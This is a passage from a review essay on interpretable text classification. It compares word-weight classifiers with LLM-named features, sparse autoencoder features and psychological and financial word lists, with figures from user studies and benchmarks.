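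None of these experiments tested whether people can find a shortcut that a classifier uses, which the weights revealed in the ISOT audit. Researchers could plant one, for example by adding "(Reuters)" to most of the texts in one class, and ask people to find what is wrong with the classifier. Some people would see its word weights, and others would see a post-hoc explanation of a network trained on the same texts. There is reason to expect the weights to help somewhat, since direct control over features and weights helped people debug models in earlier research cited in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026).

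### Trust

Trust is easy to raise and is weak evidence that an explanation is good. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people followed the classifier's label 78.7% of the time when the highlights showed the real weights and 73.4% when the highlights were random, and both figures were higher than with the label alone. People also followed the classifier more when they were falsely told it was only 50% accurate than when they were told nothing about its accuracy, but this effect vanished when the researchers added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

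The trust people report can also differ from how they act. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model with hidden weights, but they followed its predictions no more closely. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, the pie chart alone made judgements more accurate but did not increase trust in the classifier. Trust did increase when people saw the pie chart together with reviews or phrases.

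Letting people correct the words doesn't necessarily change their trust either. Honeycutt and colleagues had participants adjust the list of words that a classifier treated as most relevant to a text's topic. This had no measurable effect on their trust in the classifier or on how accurate they thought it was. Participants in all groups thought it became more accurate during the session, although its accuracy stayed the same. Users' satisfaction with such a feature is therefore not good evidence that their corrections work.

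Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared highlighted words with explanations in plain sentences, which a language model wrote using cues that people had mentioned in interviews. The 166 participants rated the sentences better for understanding, satisfaction, trust and support for decisions. The highlights came from a post-hoc method, so the result doesn't directly concern the weights of a linear classifier. The ratings are also opinions, and a fluent explanation built from reasons people already find convincing will naturally convince them, whether or not it describes what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg warn about such plausible but unfaithful explanations.

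### Would experts do better?

Defenders of word weights can reply that these experiments used the wrong people. A crowd worker with half an hour and no stake in the classifier is in a different position from an engineer who maintains a spam filter for years. The engineer can keep the table of weights open, sort it, search the training texts for a puzzling word, and retrain the filter without that word. The results partly support this reply. Weights were most useful while people could see them, and people understood puzzling words better when they could look at training reviews, both of which an engineer can do at any time.

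The task may also have made it harder for participants to do well. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks where a classifier imitates human judgement from tasks where it finds patterns that people don't know. Detecting fake hotel reviews is the second kind, so participants had to learn the subject and the classifier at the same time. Someone checking a topic classifier already knows that "goalie" belongs to ice hockey and would more easily notice a strange word in the list.

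But expertise doesn't fully solve the problem. The students who were confused by the coloured words were engineering graduates, mostly in computer science, though they weren't experts on fake reviews. Qu and colleagues mention an experiment in which pathologists became confused and doubted themselves when they disagreed with a system's explanations, which in that case were similar examples. An expert can also misread a suppressor or an overlapping pattern, because the list doesn't mark such weights. Experts would presumably also get more out of LIME or a linear imitation of BERT, so testing experts might raise the results for both kinds of classifier without changing which is better.

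A fair test would give engineers or moderators a classifier they use at work, let them see its word weights for weeks, and count the faults they find and correct. A second group would do the same with a neural classifier and the best available explanations. Even if the group with word weights clearly did better, the result would apply only to people with that kind of access and time. A guest whose honest review is removed has neither, so the crowd workers are a reasonable stand-in for that guest.

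## Features named by language models and tested by agreement between raters

People who see that "Chicago" is weighted as a sign of a fake hotel review are often confused about why. A feature such as "names the city but no particular place in it" would be easier to understand. A language model can both think of such features and read every text to see whether they apply, which people had to do themselves before language models.

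*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces text bottleneck models. A language model proposes a few concepts and scores every text on each, and a linear classifier predicts the label from these scores alone. For restaurant reviews, the concepts might be food quality and service, each scored +1, 0 or −1. With invented weights of 2.0 for food quality and 1.2 for service, "the pasta was wonderful, but we waited an hour" scores 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is favourable. Because the language model reads whole sentences, it can also interpret the negation in "the pasta was not good".

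According to *ClinStructor* (2025), the program finds more concepts by collecting the texts on which the classifier makes its largest errors and asking the language model what else might distinguish them. On 12 datasets, Ludan and colleagues' method performed comparably to GPT-4 with a few examples in the prompt and to DeBERTa, a fine-tuned BERT-type network, but worse than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The method needs several GPT-4 queries for every text, which limited the tests to about 250 texts per dataset, according to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024).

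The final sum is easier to read than a bag of words because it has a handful of weights instead of thousands. But a language model supplies the scores, and nobody can see why it gave the service a −1. A person can check that score only by rereading the review and scoring the service again, which works only if both scores are based on the same definition of "service".

### How LFD finds its features

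Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, make agreement between raters a condition for using a feature in their method, LFD (LLM-assisted Feature Discovery). They take the idea from social science, where researchers write rules for coding documents, have several people apply them independently, and report how well those people agree.

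LFD starts by showing a language model a random group of texts from each class and asking what distinguishes the groups. When this stops producing useful features, LFD switches to pairs of texts, one from each class, that are similar but not nearly identical. If two hotel reviews describe the same sort of stay and only one is fake, their subject can't distinguish them, so the language model has to look for something more specific.

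A language model can propose a pattern or a reading rule. A pattern is a search expression that a program can run, for example one that finds a final game score. A reading rule describes a judgement that requires understanding the text, such as whether it "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative".

One language model then applies the definition to the texts, and another, from a different company, applies it again without seeing the first model's answers. The program compares the two sets of answers using Cohen's kappa:

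κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of texts on which the two raters agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater finds a feature in 10% of the texts. Two raters who chose their 10% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the texts. If the raters agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.67. LFD requires a kappa of at least 0.70, so it would reject this feature.

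A feature that passes must also improve accuracy on held-out texts when the program adds it to the features already chosen. A feature that repeats an earlier one doesn't improve accuracy, so the program drops it. The search ends when no new feature helps enough.

Wang and colleagues combine the features with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each feature has a readable definition, but no single weight shows how much it contributed to the prediction. This hardly matters for the loan applications, where LFD kept only three yes-or-no features, because the whole classifier would fit in a table with eight rows, one for each combination. The same table for the 22 hotel review features would need about 4.2 million rows.

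### Accuracy with a few dozen features

Wang and colleagues tested LFD on ten tasks with 1,000 texts each. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of texts classified correctly in each of the two classes, for five of the tasks and for all ten together. TF-IDF and LFD use the same number of features on each task. "Full embedding" uses all 3,072 coordinates of a text's embedding, and "sparse probe" is logistic regression on the same coordinates with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

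| Task | Features | TF-IDF | Text bottleneck | LFD | Full embedding | Sparse probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan applications | 3 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.790 | 0.715 |
| Science and technology news | 26 | 0.705 | 0.835 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.915 |
| Sports news | 33 | 0.820 | 0.980 | 0.885 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Sarcasm | 15 | 0.570 | 0.705 | 0.575 | 0.680 | 0.750 |
| Deceptive reviews | 22 | 0.740 | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
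| Mean of ten tasks | | 0.658 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.782 | 0.790 |

LFD and text bottleneck models are tied on average, and each does better on five tasks. All the scores are multiples of 0.005, which suggests test sets of 200 texts. With so few texts, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so many differences on individual tasks may be due to chance. The gap of seven to eight points between LFD and the embedding methods is more reliable because it is an average over ten tasks.

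LFD's five-point lead over TF-IDF is little evidence about word counts in general, because TF-IDF was limited to 22 words, the length of LFD's list, and word counts normally draw on thousands. The deceptive reviews show how much this limit can matter. On the hotel reviews in the previous section, which come from the same research, logistic regression with all single words was right about 88% of the time. Even with 22 words, TF-IDF scored 0.740 on the deceptive reviews, well above both methods with named concepts.

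LFD's patterns can search for single words, so it could have used one for "Chicago". The language model probably missed such words because it was given only a few reviews at a time, and plenty of genuine reviews mention Chicago too. The difference in frequency becomes clear only when the word is counted across hundreds of reviews, as in the statistical test the researchers used to choose the 22 words.

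### Features that restate the label

For sports news, the text bottleneck model found the concept "mention of athlete or sports team". That concept alone gives a balanced accuracy of 0.972, and the full two-concept model reaches 0.980. Wang and colleagues object that such a concept explains nothing because checking for it is almost the same as checking whether the text is sports news. The language model does the classification, and the linear classifier passes on the result.

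The researchers tested whether features gave away the answer by correlating each one with the label. The correlation was 0.94 for the athlete concept. On four of the ten tasks, all of them news topics, the text bottleneck model had at least one concept above 0.60. LFD's highest correlation was 0.59, even with the filter that could have rejected features above a chosen limit switched off. The researchers also asked 38 people to rate how much each feature gave away the answer, and LFD's features got better ratings on all ten tasks. For sarcasm, four of the text bottleneck model's six concepts, including "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony", got the worst possible rating.

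Avoiding such features can lower a classifier's score considerably. On sports news, LFD needed 33 features to reach 0.885, almost ten points less than the text bottleneck model got with two. Whether to avoid them depends on what the reader wants to know. An editor can use "Mention of athlete or sports team" to see why the program filed a story about stadium funding under sports, but the feature doesn't help someone who wants to learn how sports stories differ from other news.

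A feature's correlation with the label doesn't show whether the feature restates the label, is a very good clue, or is a shortcut. In the fake-news dataset ISOT, the tag "(Reuters)" has a correlation of about 0.99 with the label "real", but it is a shortcut and not a restatement. A limit of 0.60, meant to exclude restated labels, would also reject this tag, but a shortcut with a correlation below 0.60 would pass. The LFD feature with the correlation of 0.59 is a pattern for a "standard bio template" in loan applications. It may be a sound clue about the applicants or an artifact of data collection, and neither of the two tests can show which.

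Ordinary words easily pass the correlation test. If half of the texts are sports stories, a word that occurs in 2% of the sports stories and in no other texts has a correlation of only 0.10 with the label. A bag of words avoids restating the label because it divides the evidence among many rare words, which also makes its list of weights long.

### Whether people can apply the definitions

The main audit involved 194 people and two tasks, one on sarcasm and one on science and technology news. At least three people applied each definition to the same 25 texts. Wang and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement between pairs of people and between the language model and the people's majority answer.

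| Task | Raters compared | LFD | Text bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm | two people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | language model and majority of people | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology news | two people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology news | language model and majority of people | 0.84 | 0.43 |

LFD's definitions are easier to apply consistently. The low figures in the last column are a serious problem for text bottleneck models. If a moderator and the language model often disagree about whether a post contains "subtle irony", an appeal based on the definition may not reproduce the original decision.

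People agreed better with LFD's language model than with each other. Much of this is probably because the model was compared with the majority's answer, which cancels out individual mistakes. Suppose three people each apply a pattern correctly 90% of the time, and half of the texts contain it. Any two of them will have a kappa of 0.64 with each other, but the majority will have a kappa of 0.94 with a program that makes no mistakes. So a human kappa of 0.69 can come from careless reading as well as from an unclear definition.

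The comparison may have put text bottleneck models at a disadvantage. Ludan and colleagues used GPT-4 and reported that its scores aligned well with human judgement, whereas Wang and colleagues ran the method with the smaller GPT-4o mini. None of the text bottleneck concepts passed the 0.70 threshold in Wang and colleagues' test. The failures would include "mention of athlete or sports team", which people would surely find easy to apply, and which GPT-4o mini had applied well enough to identify nearly all the sports stories. The wording of the concepts, or the way the researchers converted the answers to yes or no, may have lowered the agreement.

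Abstract definitions don't always produce low agreement. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four people marked whether short texts expressed ambition or envy, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.75 for both. However, a program had generated these texts as examples, so they were probably clearer than real posts. Agreement also depends on the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders and found that agreement fell from about 0.89 on texts that two people had labelled alike to 0.66 on texts they had labelled differently. A low kappa may therefore mean that the texts are ambiguous, even if the definition is good.

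### Patterns and reading rules

The overall figures for LFD combine patterns with reading rules. A pattern always has a kappa of 1 between two language models because both run the same search, so only the reading rules can fail the agreement test.

On science and technology news, Wang and colleagues had enough human ratings to measure agreement on five reading rules. The two language models agreed with a mean kappa of 0.75, which meets the threshold, but the figure for people was only 0.39. On the same task, the text bottleneck model's nine concepts had a human kappa of about 0.45. LFD's reading rules were therefore no clearer to people than the concepts they were meant to improve on, and its better overall figure must come from the patterns. Five features rated on 25 texts each are limited evidence, but these are the features that require a language model.

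Two language models may agree because both apply the definition correctly or because they make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the error rate by assuming that raters make mistakes independently and equally often. If each rater is wrong with probability η and half the texts have the feature, then κ = (1 − 2η)². A kappa of 0.70 corresponds to an error rate of 8%, and a kappa of 0.39 to 19%. They acknowledge that independence is their most delicate assumption, since language models are trained on overlapping text. They treat the agreement between models as an upper estimate of human agreement on reading rules.

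A model might also ignore the definition it is given and rely on what it already associates with the concept. Mamaev, Vergani and Wang (2026) tested this in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* by giving language models competing definitions of concepts such as hate speech. For all six concepts and all three models, changing the definition changed more labels on average than rewording it did, so the models do respond to what a definition requires. Because rewording alone also changed some labels, the researchers recommend always measuring its effect as well.

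### What kappa implies for literal words

The feature "contains the word 'dull'" is a text pattern, so it gets a perfect score on the agreement test, as does every other column in a bag of words. By this standard, no feature named by a language model can be clearer than a word count. Supporters of dictionaries can fairly cite this as an advantage, because anyone can verify the input to a word-based classifier.

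But perfect agreement between programs is a weak standard, because two computers that run the same neural network will also agree on whether the seventeenth coordinate of an embedding exceeds 0.3. The word differs from that coordinate in that a person can check for it by hand. This difference shows up in kappa between people but not in kappa between programs.

Kappa also measures only agreement about whether a feature is present. Everyone can agree that a review contains "problems" without knowing why the word counts as favourable, and this kind of gap confused people in the experiments on word weights. The definition of a reading rule, by contrast, can suggest why the rule matters, but people may disagree about when it applies.

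Wan and colleagues' compression dictionary would score poorly on a test of agreement with human raters, because it can activate the feature "free call" for a message that doesn't contain that phrase.

### Word lists scored by embeddings

*SenteCon* (Lin and Morency, 2023) starts from existing, human-made word lists. Psychologists often use LIWC, a lexicon that sorts 6,548 words into categories, 52 of which concern topics. The usual method counts how many words from each category a text contains. SenteCon instead averages the embeddings of a category's words and measures how similar a sentence's embedding is to that average. A variant, SenteCon+, averages the embeddings of sentences that contain those words, taken from the same kind of text as the task. With either version, a sentence can score high on a category without using any of its words.

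The table gives accuracy in percent on sentences from film reviews (SST) and on full reviews (IMDb). MPNet is the BERT-type network that supplies the embeddings.

| Features | SST | IMDb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIWC word counts | 67.8 | 76.7 |
| SenteCon+ with LIWC, network not fine-tuned | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| MPNet, not fine-tuned | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| SenteCon+ with LIWC, network fine-tuned | 93.2 | 95.0 |
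| MPNet, fine-tuned | 93.4 | 95.1 |

With fine-tuning, SenteCon's 52 named categories are as accurate as the full embedding, but the names describe the scores less well. Lin and Morency tested this by asking six people to rate each of 100 sentences from television dialogue on every category. Before fine-tuning, SenteCon's scores matched these ratings significantly better than LIWC's word counts did, but after fine-tuning they matched significantly worse.

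Lin and Morency write that the reason isn't obvious. Fine-tuning may rearrange the embeddings around the label, moving favourable and unfavourable sentences far apart. A sentence's similarity to almost any category would then depend on its label, so the classifier could recover the label from these similarities regardless of the categories' names. If so, 52 random word lists should work nearly as well as LIWC's categories after fine-tuning, which would be easy to check.

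Word counts should be compared with SenteCon without fine-tuning, because that is the version whose feature names fit. LIWC is a weak baseline because it covers so few words. Without fine-tuning, SenteCon's best score on IMDb reviews was 88.3%, using a different lexicon. Paskov and colleagues reached 90.6% on these reviews using sequences of up to five words. They used far more features, but each one was a literal string.

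### Rules with added words

A Tsetlin machine classifies texts using rules such as "contains 'parliament' and contains 'election'". For each rule, the program keeps a counter for every word. Training raises or lowers these counters, and the rule includes the words whose counters are above the midpoint. Each rule that matches a text votes for or against a class. Rules can also require a word to be absent, which solves the negation problem that single-word weights could not solve. Together, the rules "contains 'good' and doesn't contain 'not'" and "contains 'bad' and contains 'not'" match exactly the favourable reviews in that example.

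This ability did not help much in practice. In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) cite accuracies on SST-2 of 75.6% for a Tsetlin machine, 75.5% for TF-IDF and 94.0% for BERT. They think the remaining problem is that the rules can't connect words with similar meanings.

GPT-4o listed reasons why a text might belong to a class, such as "positive due to plot", and wrote 200 example texts for each reason. A first Tsetlin machine learned which words are typical of each reason. When the program detects a reason in a real text, it adds that reason's typical words to the text's features, and a second Tsetlin machine learns from the combined list. The trained classifier needs no language model. Accuracy rose to 85.2% on SST-2 and from 88.3% to 93.1% on AG News, where BERT has 94.8%. All the scores for other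 methods come from earlier papers, so the conditions may differ.

The added words make the rules misleading. One of the paper's examples is the review "A crazy ride with a twisted ending." The program adds "plot", "twist", "engaging", "storyline" and "writing", and a rule that requires "plot", "twist" and "ending" then labels the review positive. A reader of the rule would expect to find "plot" in the review. As with "free call", people checking for the word would not find it, although the program counts it as present.

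In a worse example, the method adds the words "immune", "suppression" and "evasion" to the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression", and a rule then tags it as being about immune evasion in cancer. Gao and colleagues present this as a correction. The dataset's label may well mark a topic, which would include negative findings, but the rule would apply the same tag if the sentence said there was evidence. Gao and colleagues judged interpretability from such examples and did not test it with people.

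### Features that evolve

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) limits the classifier to ten yes-or-no questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the questions and answers them for every text, and logistic regression learns a weight for each question. The program then prompts the language model for better questions, listing the texts the classifier got wrong and the questions that made no difference. It repeats this 15 times and keeps a new set of questions only if it improves accuracy.

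| Dataset | TF-IDF | First ten questions | Evolved questions | Language model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotions in online comments | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

The search used only 500 texts per dataset, and these accuracies are averages over three small test sets, so differences of a few points mean little. The small sample also puts TF-IDF at a disadvantage, because it has to learn a weight for every word. With the full AG News collection, word counts score about 92, more than any method in this table.

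One of the most heavily weighted features on AG News is "Contains sports-specific terminology (athlete names, team abbreviations, league names)". This is nearly the same as the athlete concept, and by LFD's criteria it would count as a restatement of "sports". Butler and colleagues don't test for restatement or for agreement between raters. One language model both writes and answers the questions, so its interpretation of a question could differ from a person's.

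The credit data are tables of numbers that the researchers wrote out as text. The language model alone did no better than chance on them because it called 77% to 85% of the applicants risky. Butler and colleagues count discovering this bias as a benefit of readable features, but anyone could have found it by counting the model's answers. The evolved questions were more useful for the predictions themselves. Some of them, such as whether an applicant has at least one trade "insolvent for over 60 days", are comparisons that a program could make without a language model.

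### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers can also look for features in a language model's internal numbers instead of asking the model for them. The model represents each token as a vector of a few thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder converts this vector into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the vector from the few that are not. Each position in the list is a feature. A language model typically names a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest and describing what they have in common.

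*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) used these features to detect toxic comments, harmful requests and attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues added up each feature's values over all the tokens in a text, recorded whether the total exceeded 1, and trained logistic regression on the resulting ones and zeros. Classifiers using these features often beat both TF-IDF and a plain probe, a linear classifier on the network's vector for the last token.

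The advantage over the plain probe is small where the paper gives exact figures. For toxic comments in several languages, the best features had a macro-F1 of 0.794, compared with 0.792 for the plain probe on the same layer. On an earlier layer, the plain probe scored higher, at 0.772 to 0.759. The classifier also used at least 16,000 features, so its list of weights is as unwieldy as that of a bag of words. With only the 10 to 50 features that differed most between the classes, macro-F1 on this task was mostly between 0.72 and 0.77.

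Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder features with plain probes on 113 datasets. They tried several methods and kept the one that did best on validation texts. Including the sparse features among the methods slightly lowered the average test score. It also didn't help when training texts were few, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

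Kantamneni and colleagues' results also suggest why other researchers have found that sparse features beat plain probes. When both methods used only the last token, the sparse features won on 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when each sparse feature took its highest value over all tokens and the plain probe still used only the last one. It fell to 8.7% when the plain probe could also use all the tokens. Gallifant and colleagues gave their sparse features all the tokens and their plain probe only the last one, so part of the advantage they found may have the same cause, although they point to differences in how the two teams selected features. None of Kantamneni and colleagues' baselines counted words, so their study doesn't show how a bag of words would have done on these datasets.

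The names of the features are also unreliable. One feature identified texts about Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Two people applying that description might agree on every text and still be wrong about the feature. A test of such names therefore has to compare people's judgments with when the feature is active, as the LFD audit compared people's judgments with the language model's.

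Even a name that fits can be too broad. In English, a feature named "mentions of living rooms" ranked a text that mentioned one above a text that didn't 99% of the time. On French translations of the same texts, this fell to 64%, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. The name would lead a reader to expect the feature to work in French too, whereas a reader of a word list can see that the entry "living room" won't match French text.

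Sparse features revealed a shortcut in a collection of human-written and machine-written texts. The feature that best separated the two groups responded mainly to punctuation, and the machine-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop. But Kantamneni and colleagues found the same shortcut with a plain probe by looking at which tokens it responded to most strongly.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding concepts nobody has thought of, though they accept that other methods may be better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use them to find such concepts in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, for instance when studying which headlines attract clicks. Their program selects the features that best predict clicks, and a language model turns each into a hypothesis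 such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Researchers can then check the hypothesis on new headlines without the autoencoder, so a wrong name does less harm than it would in a classifier that depends on the feature.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for checking features in a classifier already in use. For each feature, the tool shows passages that activate it and the classifier's mistakes on texts containing those passages. One feature in a news classifier, for example, responds to sports statistics. Users can also enter their own text to see whether a feature responds. Entering the phrase in English and then in French would have shown that the living-room feature's name was misleading.

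## Word-based classifiers in practical use

Researchers in finance and psychology have worked with word lists for decades and had their own reasons to check them. Their experience is a better guide than experiments to what people do with readable features when they have time and care about the result. Participants in an experiment look at a classifier's features for an hour or two because someone has asked them to.

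### A word list for company reports

Companies on US stock exchanges file an annual report called a 10-K. To measure how pessimistic these reports were, finance researchers often counted words from the negative list of the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, which was made for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, counted the list's words in 50,115 reports filed between 1994 and 2008. They judged that 73.8% of the matches were words that aren't usually negative in a financial report. "Tax" and "costs" were the most common. The list also includes "vice", which in a 10-K is usually part of the title "vice-president".

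Some of the errors could mislead a researcher instead of just adding noise. "Mine" was the most common "negative" word in the reports of coal and precious-metal companies, and it made up more than a quarter of the negative count in one report by Coeur d'Alene Mines. "Cancer" ranked high on the list for drug makers. A researcher who found that a high Harvard count correlated with low stock returns might therefore have found only that some industries were doing badly.

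Loughran and McDonald chose the Harvard list partly because it was not proprietary, so they could see exactly which words produced the totals. Anyone who knew accounting could see the problem by sorting the words by frequency. They then went through every word that occurs in at least 5% of the reports and wrote a new list of 2,337 negative words. About half are also on the Harvard list, and the additions include "misstatement", "litigation" and "felony".

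They tested both lists against each company's stock return, relative to the market's, over the four days from the filing date. When they sorted the reports into five groups by the share of words on the Harvard list, the returns showed no pattern. With the new list, reports with a larger share of negative words had lower returns. But the correlation with returns was −0.021 for the new list and −0.004 for the Harvard list, so even the new list accounts for only about 0.04% of the variation in returns.

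Weighting words by how rare they are could also have corrected much of the error without anyone reading the list. When Loughran and McDonald used a form of TF-IDF instead of plain proportions, the two lists gave similar results. Their version gives zero weight to a word that occurs in every report, so "tax" hardly counts. But it also gives little weight to "loss", which really is negative, because the word occurs in more than 90% of the reports. A person reading the list could delete "tax" and keep "loss".

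### Companies that know the list

Loughran and McDonald decided against publishing a short list of the words with the largest effect on returns because they expected company managers to avoid those words. They hoped a long list would be harder to avoid.

Companies seem to have avoided the words anyway. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, 2020) used download records from the US Securities and Exchange Commission to estimate how much of each company's audience consisted of programs. They counted an internet address as a program if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day. Up to 2010, tone followed parallel trends at companies with many program readers and companies with few. After the new list came out in 2011, the companies with many program readers reduced their use of its negative words relative to the others.

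The researchers found no such change for the Harvard words, which they take as a sign that companies were reacting to the new list. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because words like "tax" and "costs" account for most occurrences of Harvard words, and a company can hardly leave them out of its annual report. The comparison between companies with many and few program readers is more convincing.

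Companies may adapt to neural networks too. The journal version, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), also examines the release of BERT in 2018 and again attributes a decrease in negative tone to companies writing for programs that read their text. BERT has no word list to avoid, but a company can run a draft through a classifier and reword it until the score improves. Cao and colleagues mention reports that some investor relations departments were already testing drafts this way. A published list makes evasion easier because a writer can look up the words without running a classifier, but access to a classifier's scores is enough to evade it.

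When spam filters blocked particular words, senders misspelled them, for example by writing "V1agra", or filled their messages with harmless words to outweigh the suspicious ones. Senders who didn't know which words a filter looked for could send test messages to their own accounts and see which arrived.

An operator can read a word-based filter's weights without publishing them. Keeping the weights secret makes evasion harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking decisions, including honest senders who want to know why a message was blocked. A neural filter with good post-hoc explanations would pose the same problem, because publishing the explanations would also help spammers.

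### Psychological word lists and language models

*GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024) compared psychological word lists with language models on 213 news headlines that people had rated from 1 to 7. The word lists were LIWC for sentiment and the NRC Emotion Lexicon for four emotions. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings.

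| Rated quality | Word lists | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Anger | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Fear | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Joy | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sadness | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The word-list scores already reversed any emotional word within three words after a negation, so negation doesn't explain the gap. Headlines are hard for word lists because they are short and may contain no listed words. Researchers have validated LIWC against what writers do and report about themselves. Rathje and colleagues also point out that its developers did not necessarily design it to reproduce other people's ratings of a text.

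A newer study did use self-reports, and LIWC again did much worse than a neural model. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), 279 Korean call-centre workers described their mood and stress aloud three times a day for 15 days and rated their stress from 0 to 10. Age, personality, depressive symptoms and other background data explained 13.2% of the variance in daily stress. Adding 13 LIWC categories raised this to 16.9%, adding 13 similar features scored by GPT-5.2 instead raised it to 30.4%, and adding both sets raised it to 31.3%.

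The comparison puts LIWC at some disadvantage because LIWC doesn't support Korean. The researchers had GPT-5.2 translate the transcripts into English first, and a translation can keep a sentence's meaning while losing the words that LIWC counts. Still, LIWC added less than one point once the GPT-5.2 features were in the model. Measures with the same name can also disagree. The two methods' daily scores for "anxiety" correlated at only 0.08, compared with 0.79 for references to other people.

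Word lists did much better in *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well methods could recognize posts from a given Reddit community. The posts came from 11 communities on subjects such as grief, addiction and eating disorders. A method's score was how often it ranked a random post from the given community above a random post from the others, so guessing would score 0.50.

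| Method | 100 training posts | 4,000 training posts | No training posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIWC with logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon with logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.93 | |
| GPT-4o | | | 0.91 |

The Suicide Risk Lexicon has 49 categories. GPT-4 Turbo helped draft the entries, and clinicians checked them. With enough labelled posts, the lexicon performed slightly better than GPT-4o, which was given only a prompt.

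This result is compatible with the poor results on headlines. Reddit communities differ largely by topic, and topics have their own vocabulary, as the benchmarks showed. Logistic regression also learned how much each category should count, whereas the headline scores used the lists without trained weights. Training weights is therefore worthwhile for anyone who wants to use a word list and has thousands of labelled texts. With only 100 labelled posts, both lists fell well behind GPT-4o.

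Low and colleagues also tested whether each classifier recognized expressions that clinicians consider typical of a problem, such as "anorexia" for eating disorders. A classifier can miss such a rare word and still score well on ordinary posts. The LIWC classifier recognized 88% of the expressions on average, GPT-4o 94% and the Suicide Risk Lexicon 98%. The lexicon's result means little because the test expressions came from the lexicon. The LIWC classifier's failures show that readable categories can leave out obvious parts of a subject.

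### Learning from the categories

Psychologists often want to know how two groups of texts differ, which accurate predictions alone don't show. In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026), adding LIWC to depression classifiers brought little consistent improvement in accuracy, but LIWC was still useful for describing how the language of people with depression differed in each collection of texts. A description of one collection didn't necessarily apply to another, partly because the people were responding to different questions or situations.

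Named categories can also make a predictable result look like a discovery. Low and colleagues used the lexicon's categories to predict which conversations with a crisis counselling service would end with a request for emergency services. The strongest predictor was talk about lethal means. But the comparison group consisted of conversations in which people expressed suicidal desire without a plan, means or a time frame. The two groups were therefore almost certain to differ in talk about means, much as "mention of athlete or sports team" was almost certain to identify sports news.

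The category "police and incarceration" ranked fourth. Mentions of the police may be a sign of risk, but people may also mention them because the counsellor has said that help is on the way. Checking this would require seeing whether the police came up before or after the decision to send help. Readers can raise this doubt because the categories have meaningful names, unlike embedding coordinates, but the names aren't enough to resolve it. The ranking also doesn't show whether a category raised or lowered the predicted risk.

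The category scores came from comparing embeddings, as in SenteCon, so a text can score high for "lethal means" without containing any phrase from that category.

Word counts can also help people check what an opaque measure responds to, without replacing it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* used a language model to rate "self-distance" in psychotherapy messages, then correlated the ratings with 66 LIWC variables. The ratings rose with "she", "he", "they" and the past tense, and fell with "I" and the present tense, as expected from an older measure of self-distance based on pronouns and verb tenses. They also fell with words for feelings and anxiety, so the language model may have been responding partly to emotion.

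### Word filters for training data

Developers of language models use filters to decide which web pages to train on. The filter for C4, a large collection of web text, discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting offensive searches, contains slurs and "porn", but also "sex".

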